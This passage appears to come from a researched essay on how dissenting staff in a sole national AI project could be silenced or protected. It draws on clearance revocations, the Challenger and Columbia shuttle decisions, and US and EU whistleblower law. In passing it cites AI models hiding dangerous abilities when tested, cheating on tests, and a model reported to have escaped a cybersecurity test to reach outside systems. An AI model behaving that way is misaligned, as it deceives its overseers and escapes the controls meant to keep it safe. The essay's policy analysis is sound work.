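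Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his clearance. Ali called the revocation "retribution" for representing people who had complained about the government, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) reports. The order did not help the other people on the list, who numbered 14 according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. The administration obeyed but, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke the clearance again themselves. It also appealed, arguing that the constitution leaves such decisions to the executive, as summarised in Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026).

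Other orders affected people who had criticised nobody. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had defended the security of the 2020 election. Trump accused him of abusing his office to suppress conservative opinions. The same order suspended clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and he resigned within days. If a government can do this, a dissenter's prospective employer has to consider whether hiring her could bring similar penalties on the company, which weakens her outside options even in jobs that need no clearance.

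Trump also moved against the clearances of whole law firms. The Texas Lawbook reports that he accused firms of weaponising the legal system, degrading elections and discriminating by race in hiring. Four federal judges struck down the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. When the appeals court in Washington heard the cases on 14 May 2026, the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said the president had skipped the 13-step analysis agencies normally carry out (*Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The government replied that courts may not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason is a person's race or religion (*DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, Foretek, 2026).

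One of the three judges, Neomi Rao, seemed to accept part of this when she heard Zaid's case. Zaid's lawyer argued that courts could at least step in when a president had skipped the individual assessment. Rao was not persuaded, and Law & Crime quotes her as saying that if a lawsuit challenges the substance of a revocation, "it's just not for the Article III courts", meaning the federal courts. The lawyer replied that he did not read the precedent that way. Even if he is right, the protection is narrow, because an official who wanted to silence one AI researcher would only have to open a file on her and go through the usual steps.

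The director of national intelligence revoked 37 more clearances on 19 August 2025 and announced it on the social network X. The stated reasons included politicising intelligence and failing to safeguard it. One of the 37 was Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years and says nobody has ever given him a specific allegation. *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) argues that the purpose was to frighten serving officials into silence. Hannah cannot know that, but he quotes the email in which a friend told him the news. The friend asked what he had done and whether his writings had been openly anti-Trump, so at least one person who knew him suspected at once that the offence was something he had written.

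Most of the people on these lists were politicians, former officials or lawyers. None of the cases involved an engineer who had disputed a test result. A government that needed such an engineer's skills might treat her more gently. But the cases show that recent officials have been willing to use clearances against critics, and that the critics who got their clearances back had to go to court.

### When the dissenter is a real risk

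Any project with dangerous secrets has to be able to remove people quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Someone inside an AI project could copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that contain everything it has learned, and anyone who received them could run the model. If officials had to prove their suspicions before suspending someone, the weights might be stolen before they finished. The Supreme Court also reasonably doubted in *Egan* that outsiders could decide how much risk is acceptable, because a clearance is a prediction about future behaviour.

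Dissent doesn't make a person trustworthy. Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing that the story he told security officers in 1943 was a lie, which he had told partly to protect a friend. An AI project could reasonably worry about a researcher who did the same today, whatever she thought of its safety tests. Eugene Zuckert, one of the commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer, wrote in the Atomic Energy Commission's published opinions that the combination of "seriously disturbing actions and events" raised the risk beyond acceptable bounds. He could have reached that conclusion without objecting to Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb.

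Dissent by itself, however, is a poor indicator of spying. Fuchs signed no petition and had reason to avoid attention. Suppose a project has 2,000 cleared staff, of whom two would steal its weights, and 20 people have objected to a safety declaration. Even if objectors were five times as likely as their colleagues to be thieves, only about 1 in 200 of them would be. If managers suspended all 20, they would have about a 10 percent chance of removing a thief, and they would lose the 20 people most willing to tell them that a model was unsafe.

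In an AI project the model itself may be dangerous, and managers who suspend people to prevent theft might remove the ones who would have noticed the danger. Some managers might still think the suspensions worthwhile because one theft could be disastrous, but that argument would be stronger if theft were the only danger.

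## The Challenger launch: a safety objection overruled

Managers can also overrule dissenters without suspending or dismissing anyone. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. NASA heard their evidence over several hours but launched anyway. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which President Reagan received that June, traced the accident to a failed seal in the right-hand booster.

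NASA was the only American organisation that flew people into space, so engineers who thought it careless had no safer shuttle programme to join. NASA's approval of the Challenger launch is the closest historical case to a premature safety declaration by a sole AI project, although the engineers who objected had only hours to argue against it.

### The seals and the cold

Thiokol built each booster in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. At ignition, rising pressure bent the metal and widened the gap the rings had to fill. The primary ring had to slide across its groove and seal before the gap grew too wide. According to a Thiokol memo, the secondary ring would very probably hold if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds, was less likely to hold from 170 to 330 milliseconds, and had only a small chance after that. Roger Boisjoly, one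 of Thiokol's seal experts, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and thicken the grease, so that the primary ring sealed too late.

A year earlier, a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then, and Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings afterwards. In July 1985, he warned his superiors in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", according to Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus* (2012).

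That month Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a *launch constraint* on the shuttle because of seal damage, which required NASA to deal with the problem or formally waive the constraint before each flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. On 9 January 1986 Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, certified Challenger's boosters as ready without mentioning the O-rings.

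### The teleconference

On 27 January, forecasters predicted a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) for the launch. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, gathered the engineers and phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked that engineers, not programme managers, decide what to recommend.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 pm, Florida time. The evidence was mixed:

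| Evidence | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flight, January 1985 | 53°F at the O-rings | Heavy black soot past the primary ring in two joints |
| Shuttle flight, October 1985 | 75°F | Some soot past the primary ring, but less of it and not as black |
| Rocket motor fired on the ground | 36°F outside, about 47°F at the O-rings | No damage and no leak past the primary ring |
| Laboratory tests with cold gas | About 30°F | No difference from warmer tests |

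McDonald objected to using the ground firing as evidence. Staff had kept the motor in a heated building until about six hours before the test and had filled holes in the putty that protected its seals, which they did not do for flights. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get data on how cold rubber recovers its shape.

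Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. When Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, Kilminster supported the engineers. Mulloy replied that the data did not change NASA's reasons for accepting the seals. He objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and, by his own account, may have said that the limit could delay launching until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. McDonald recalled another NASA official saying that mornings would be warm enough by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

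Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the Thiokol staff in Utah talked for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed the photographs of the soot again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

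Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that if the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would hold. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

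NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald testified to the Rogers Commission that he expected to have to sign it, as Thiokol's representative at the launch site, and refused. Kilminster agreed to sign it in Utah and fax it that night. While waiting for the fax, McDonald urged the NASA officials beside him to cancel the launch because of the cold seals, ice on the launch pad and a storm that was keeping the booster recovery ships away. They told him that these were not his problems but they would pass on his concerns.

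That night Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and discussed the ships and the ice but not the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Early next morning, Marshall's director saw Kilminster's signed fax and considered the matter settled. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials later said they had not known about Thiokol's objection, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

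Boisjoly still disagreed with the managers' decision, but the fax presented it as Thiokol's agreed position, and the engineers' silence on the call seemed to confirm that. As in the earlier calculation about a quiet AI project, silence was poor evidence of safety because people who had just lost an argument had little reason to repeat it.

### Having to prove that the launch was unsafe

NASA's procedures required contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. McDonald testified that Marshall had always made him justify even minor defects, and that this was "the way it should be". That night, he and Boisjoly both felt that Thiokol instead had to prove its boosters were not ready. Lund told the Commission that he realised only days later that they had been looking for proof that the motor would fail, and "were unable to do that".

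Suppose the people deciding will accept up to a 5 percent chance of disaster, and the evidence shows only that the chance is between 1 and 20 percent. The shuttle stays on the ground if the engineers have to show that the chance is below 5 percent, but it flies if they have to show that the chance is above 5 percent, even though the evidence and the tolerance for risk are the same.

NASA treated another contractor similarly the next morning. Rockwell, which had built the shuttle orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that ice on the pad would not damage the orbiter. One of Rockwell's vice-presidents later explained that he had never said "no-go", only that the company could not prove the launch safe, as NASA normally asked it to do. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but criticised NASA for apparently requiring Rockwell, too, to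 prove that launching was dangerous.

Better analysis might have helped Thiokol's engineers. The Commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those without seal damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300:

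(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

This calculation benefits from hindsight, because investigators knew from the accident which pattern to look for. But NASA and Thiokol already had the records. If NASA had asked for proof that the cold was safe, someone would have had more reason to include the undamaged flights in the comparison.

A safety case is supposed to make the project prove that its AI model is safe. NASA's written procedures placed the same burden of proof on those who wanted to launch the shuttle, but a few managers reversed it in one evening without changing any rules. Staff who suspect that a model is hiding dangerous abilities would be in a position similar to Boisjoly's if managers asked them to prove it before a deadline.

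### A supplier with one customer

Hardy's promise not to launch against Thiokol's advice effectively gave the company a veto. Reinartz's deputy had also told him that evening that NASA should not launch if Thiokol still objected. If Thiokol's managers had repeated their first recommendation, NASA would probably have waited. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers changed it at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

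NASA depended on Thiokol, the only company making the shuttle's boosters. Thiokol made other rockets, but only NASA bought shuttle boosters, and NASA had been considering a second supplier. In the earlier game between a researcher and her managers, a researcher whom the managers badly need can win an argument only if she can credibly threaten to leave, and Thiokol could hardly threaten to give up the shuttle.

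The evidence about the managers' motives is circumstantial. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, and Lund blamed the reversed burden of proof. Lund's explanation is compatible with commercial pressure, since a supplier that fears losing its only customer for a product may more readily accept that customer's standard of proof.

Dependence on a single customer could therefore weaken dissent even among people who can easily change jobs. If a sole AI project hired a company to test its models, the testers might be free to work elsewhere, but their employer might have no other customer for that work. The company's managers could overrule the testers to keep the contract, and the project would then have an outside certificate of safety to show its overseers.

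### What Boisjoly and McDonald could do

Boisjoly would have achieved little by resigning that night, because NASA already had his charts and planned to launch within hours. A threat to leave might have had more effect the previous autumn, when he was trying to get data. But leaving would have meant giving up work on the joint he wanted to fix, since no other rocket company helped build it.

McDonald refused to sign, and so withdrew from the decision without leaving his job. His refusal did not stop the launch, because Kilminster could sign instead. A right to refuse would protect the public better if nobody else could sign in the dissenter's place, which is part of the case for formal authority to stop work.

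Both men could also have tried to reach more senior officials. When a commissioner asked McDonald about this, he said he had been certain that NASA's managers would pass the objection up. Boisjoly thought managers had the right to decide once they had heard their engineers, and saw no point in going further. Neither gave fear of losing his job as the reason. By Boisjoly's account, Ebeling, who had called the first meeting, said only a few sentences during the teleconference. Driving to work the next morning, Ebeling told his daughter that "we are going to have a catastrophic event today", according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

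McDonald and Boisjoly suffered more for testifying about the objection than for making it. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalls that company lawyers told the witnesses to answer only yes or no. He, McDonald and Thompson ignored the lawyers, and Boisjoly gave the commissioners his memos. Thiokol then moved him and McDonald into jobs without direct contact with NASA. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* quotes McDonald telling the Commission on 2 May, "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job." The chairman, William Rogers, said the two should have been promoted. Thiokol denied having demoted anyone.

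In June the company's chief executive, Charles Locke, told a House committee that Thiokol had wanted to avoid friction between McDonald and NASA, and had similar concerns about Boisjoly. He denied any intention to punish them. Even on his account, part of the reason Thiokol moved two engineers who had told the truth was to protect its relationship with a customer.

By then, a House resolution from May had proposed temporarily banning NASA from giving Thiokol contracts because of its treatment of the whistleblowers (Congressional Record Index, *Morton Thiokol, Inc*, 1986). Thiokol put McDonald in charge of a task force to redesign the joint. Boisjoly thought this was a "superficial restoration" and that McDonald had only got his old job back. But McDonald later became a vice-president and stayed with the company until he retired in 2001, which suggests that the restoration was more than superficial.

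Under pressure from Congress, Thiokol officially restored Boisjoly's contact with NASA too, but some colleagues thought the testimony was damaging the company, and he found the atmosphere unbearable. He stopped work in July 1986 and later received disability pay of 60 percent of his salary for up to two years.

Thiokol's dependence on NASA had probably made it give way before the launch, and it also made the company vulnerable to Congress. Legislators could threaten the contractors of a sole AI project in the same way. They might find it harder to threaten the project itself, because cutting its budget would stop work that many of them consider vital. Congress had also learned about the Thiokol reassignments from a transcript that the Commission made public.

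### When risk becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage, without managers breaking its rules or knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. The damage was a departure from the design, but when it first appeared, engineers and managers studied it and concluded that the seals had enough margin. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance*. On the night before the launch, she argued, both sides followed the standards they had developed together, including the expectation that engineers would support a warning with numbers.

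Some of the testimony supports her. Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor under Mulloy, told the Rogers Commission that he had never refused to waive a launch constraint. McDonald and other Thiokol staff had not realised that the seal damage was a formal constraint. In December 1985 McDonald himself had suggested removing O-ring damage from a list of open problems, because other reviews already covered it. Boisjoly had also thought it acceptable to keep flying in normal weather.

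The shuttle's past success was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Mulloy argued against a new temperature limit by pointing out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. But if every launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 launches without one would still have been about 38 percent.

If Vaughan is right, a choice of employers would have done little to produce objections in the early years, because people who have come to accept a risk have no reason to resign over it. Rivals could still have helped, because engineers at a company that had never flown with damaged seals might have been shocked by what Thiokol and NASA considered routine. Staff at a sole AI project could get used to models that occasionally cheat on tests, for example, and no other laboratory in the country would be working on comparable models by different standards.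 But competing laboratories can also get used to the same faults, especially if they copy each other's tests and hire each other's staff.

Vaughan's theory explains the years before the launch better than the final evening, when several engineers objected and managers overruled them. Vaughan argues that the managers heard a weak technical argument, not a clear warning. The Commission judged them more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that the joints were hazardous and that managers at both Thiokol and Marshall either knew this or ought to have known it.

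Mulloy had also acted cautiously before. In 1983, after a booster nozzle eroded unusually badly on one flight, he refused to let the next shuttle fly until NASA had replaced a similar part, and this delayed the launch by about two months. NASA had no domestic rival then either, so the lack of competition did not always stop its managers from putting safety before the schedule.

### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During its launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers turned down or failed to pursue three requests for images. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven people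 aboard died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the burden of proof had shifted again. Managers wanted engineers to show that the photographs were necessary, but the engineers needed the photographs to show how badly the foam had damaged the wing. NASA had also come to accept foam strikes as normal, much as it had accepted soot on the O-rings, and the board drew on Vaughan's work to explain this.

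After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters and an anonymous system for reporting hazards, and it flew 87 missions without losing another crew. But the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that the safety organisation depended for money and staff on the programmes it was supposed to check, and that it had been largely silent during Columbia's flight. The board recommended an independently funded technical authority with control over all waivers. A sole AI project could likewise keep its safety office for decades while the office lost the independence it needed to challenge managers.

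Both accidents happened at an organisation without a domestic rival, but competition might not have prevented them. Boeing had a strong competitor in Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, and that rivalry added to the pressure to finish the aircraft quickly. Some Boeing employees had raised safety concerns before two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Columbia's engineers were less outspoken than Boisjoly had been. Rodney Rocha, who had led the requests for photographs, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to the managers, and later said he had not wanted to bypass his superiors.

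## Whistleblower law when the project is secret

An engineer whose managers have overruled her can take the matter to a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples finds signs that a new model hides dangerous abilities when it detects a test. Her managers have declared the model safe anyway. She thinks the declaration is false but knows of no law that anyone has broken. The table shows her position in four workplaces.

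| Where she works | Who is covered | What she may report | Whom she may tell | If her employer punishes her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in California | Employees, but only some of them for dangers that break no law | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | She can sue |
| Company in the European Union | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and former staff | An actual or likely breach of the EU's AI Act | The employer, a public authority or, in some conditions, the public | She can sue, and the employer has to justify its action |
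| Federal contractor outside intelligence | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is broken | Congress, an inspector general, other listed officials, or responsible managers | She complains to an inspector general and can later sue |
| Classified intelligence programme | Government employees and contractors' employees | The same kind of danger | Designated superiors, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees | Officials in the executive branch review her case |

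### A company in California

California's general whistleblower law, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), bars employers from silencing staff who report violations of the law. It would not help a dissenting researcher much if she knows of no violation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, fills part of this gap by forbidding the developers of the largest AI models to punish "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

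Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A tester would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team. Courts may have to decide which reading is right. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

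A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. In the researcher's case, the model's hidden abilities might count as evading control. But she would have to judge the size of a disaster that has not happened, and LawAI worries that this will discourage people from reporting. It notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

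She might have a violation to report after all. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated SB 53 may report it to the authorities. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so managers who interpreted ambiguous results too hopefully could have made a premature safety declaration without breaking the law.

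In that case, SB 53 could protect her job, but her report might achieve little and the model could stay in use. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make them change course.

If the company retaliated, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to its decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge could issue a temporary order in her favour while the case continued, and would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, less than four days of her $1 million salary, so a lawsuit would probably deter the company more.

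SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must give the employee monthly updates and show the reports to directors every quarter. LawAI warns that if few people can use the channel, managers may be able to guess who made a report. SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, and it leaves out contractors and outside evaluators such as METR.

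Two exceptions in SB 53 could matter a great deal if a Californian company became the sole AI project. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A government contract could therefore remove some of the employees' protection even if the company kept the same offices, managers and staff.

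### The federal bill

Congress has considered a national law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025), which has sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill would protect people who disclose a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, as well as those who report violations of law. This would suit the researcher because she could describe the danger without having to prove that the declaration was illegal.

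The bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Someone who suffered reprisals would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current law with the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen the breakout and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

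The bill has made little progress on its own. It went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, records no action since. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released that bill's final text on 8 December. Even if the final text includes the amendment, the protections were not yet law.

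### A company in the European Union

In Europe, the researcher would rely on two laws together. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain European laws, and the AI Act of 2024 extends that protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues of the person reporting who might suffer reprisals.

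She would still need a breach to report, but the AI Act makes one easier to find. Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they pose. If managers cancelled necessary tests or ignored the results, the company may have broken this duty even if the managers never lied. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur, so she could report before the model is released.

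She could report to a public authority without telling her employer first. The directive would protect her for going public if the authority failed to act within three months (six in complicated cases), or if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. SB 53 does not protect going public in the second case. She would need to have reasonably believed that her information was true, but she would not lose protection if it turned out to be wrong.

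Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, once a researcher had shown that she made a report and was then harmed, for example by losing her job, her employer would have to prove that it acted for justified reasons unrelated to the report. The directive also overrides contracts that waive these rights. Compensation depends on national law, so the same dismissal could cost an employer much more in one country than in another.

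European law also has a gap for secret projects. The AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A sole European project that sold its models to the public would still have duties under the Act, but staff at a purely military one would have to depend on whatever protection their own country gave them.

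### A federal contractor

Federal contractor law suits a dissenting safety researcher better than SB 53 in one respect, because she does not need to predict 50 casualties or identify a broken law. Title 41 of the U.S. Code (*Public Contracts*) protects a contractor's employee who reasonably believes that her information is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She may tell a member of Congress, an inspector general, the GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court, or a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct.

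The law does not protect disclosures to the press or to an outside evaluator. It forbids contractors from retaliating even at a government official's request, unless the official had the authority to order the reprisal and left the contractor no choice. This would matter in a sole project, where the company and the agency supervising it might both want the declaration to stand.

If the company punished her, she would have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses or does not decide in time, she can sue the company and ask for a jury trial. She would usually wait up to 210 days before she could sue, or about 13 months if she agreed to the longest extension.

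She would lose this protection if she worked for an intelligence agency. The law excludes disclosures by a contractor's employee that relate to an intelligence agency's activities, or that she discovered while working for one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Scope of subpart* says that contractors for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard come under a separate law. That law, the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §4701*, also excludes intelligence work.

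Two researchers at the same company could therefore run the same test and have different rights. If the Energy Department paid one of them to test a model for a civilian research programme, she could eventually ask a jury for damages, but a colleague paid by an intelligence agency could not do so under the contractor law. The government could give a sole project's staff weaker protection by putting an intelligence agency in charge of the contract, even if it chose that agency for a good reason, such as its experience in guarding secrets from foreign spies.

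### A classified intelligence programme

Whistleblower law would still cover the kind of danger a dissenting safety researcher wants to report from inside an intelligence programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018) includes both contractors and government employees among intelligence whistleblowers. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* protects disclosures about mismanagement and about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

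The researcher could take her concerns to an official designated by her agency's head, the appropriate inspector general, or the congressional intelligence committees. These people can see classified evidence, which reporters and ordinary courts usually cannot. They could also call in the managers and ask for the raw test results. If they were diligent and technically competent, they might give her a better hearing than a regulator who had never seen the model.

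Reporting a concern to Congress can be difficult. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set up a procedure for reporting an *urgent concern*, which includes a serious problem in running an intelligence activity that involves classified information. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

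The definition of an "urgent concern" excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". If managers had lied to Congress about a test, this exclusion would not block the researcher's complaint. But if they had reported the results correctly and called a 1 percent chance of disaster acceptable, they could say that she merely disagreed with their policy. Her complaint might then not count as an urgent concern, even if it was about the most important judgement in the project.

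In 2019 the procedure broke down over a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not send it to Congress within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity under his authority. Congress received it weeks later, after Atkinson had told the committees that it existed and the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. An AI researcher's complaint might attract much less attention, and without public pressure a similar legal objection could stop it from ever reaching Congress.

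The 1998 Act did not forbid reprisals. Congress banned them in 2014 but left enforcement to the president. The researcher could ask inspectors general to investigate, but unlike employees of other contractors, she could not take her case to a jury. If the agency withdrew her clearance, she would have to use the separate appeals process described earlier, which has a low success rate.

### Secrecy agreements and the Espionage Act

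Before the government shows the researcher anything classified, she must sign Standard Form 312 (SF-312), the government's standard secrecy agreement. She promises never to give classified information to anyone without authority to receive it. The promise covers what she has heard as well as documents, and it continues after she leaves. If she breaks it, the government can withdraw her clearance, remove her from her job and claim any money she made from the disclosure.

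Like OpenAI's old exit agreements, the form binds people for life, but it covers only classified information. A former government researcher could publicly call the project reckless if she revealed no secrets. The form also preserves her legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and inspectors general. But publishing the classified evidence that would make her criticism convincing would break the agreement and could send her to prison.

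Some staff must also submit their writing to the government before they publish it. Agencies such as the CIA and the NSA require this *prepublication review*, as does the usual agreement for access to especially sensitive intelligence. SF-312 does not itself require it of everyone. Reviewers are supposed to remove only information the government has a right to protect, but they can delay a book or article for months while they consult other agencies.

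In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Snepp had broken his agreement and had to hand over his earnings from the book. If an AI project imposed the same review requirement, a former researcher could owe the project money for an article that revealed no secrets. Even if she submitted the article, a six-month review could make her warning useless, because the project might by then have replaced the model she was warning about.

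Despite its name, the Espionage Act of 1917 can be used against people who have never worked for a foreign country. A person with access to national defence information can face up to ten years in prison for each time she wilfully gives it to someone not entitled to it. Sharing information rather than a document is a crime under this law only if she had reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help another country. The law has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and American courts have generally refused to let defendants rely on good motives.

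Sending a detailed test log to METR, which could be an ordinary part of the researcher's job at a company, could therefore be a crime at a classified project, even if the log proved the safety declaration false. The most convincing evidence could also be the most dangerous to disclose, because a log that showed how a model had defeated its safeguards might help other people defeat them. The government would then have some reason to keep the log secret even if managers had wrongly ignored it.

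### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the NSA in 2001. He objected to Trailblazer, an expensive programme for analysing intercepted communications, and argued that a cheaper system called ThinThread worked better and protected Americans' privacy. He also thought the agency's surveillance of Americans after the September 11 attacks was illegal. He reported these concerns to his superiors, to the NSA's inspector general and to staff of the congressional intelligence committees.

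In 2002 three former NSA officials and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer, and Drake gave the investigators much of their inside information. The inspector general's report, finished in December 2004, supported important parts of the complaint and found that the NSA had used its resources inefficiently. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. The official channel produced an accurate finding, but the process was slow and the public could not read the report.

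Drake then contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun* and gave her information that he said was unclassified. In 2007 the FBI searched his home and the homes of the four people who had signed the 2002 complaint, looking for the source of a *New York Times* story about warrantless surveillance. Drake was not the source of that story. Prosecutors never charged the four signers, who had used the official procedure.

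In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts. Five were Espionage Act charges for keeping national defence information at home, not for giving it to the reporter. Drake said some of the papers came from his dealings with the Pentagon's inspectors. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year of probation and community service, and criticised the government for taking so long to charge him.

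By then Drake had lost his government career and spent most of his savings on his defence, and he was working in an Apple store. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had improperly destroyed documents relevant to Drake's case. The office was supposed to protect whistleblowers, but if Crane is right, its staff made it harder for Drake to defend himself.

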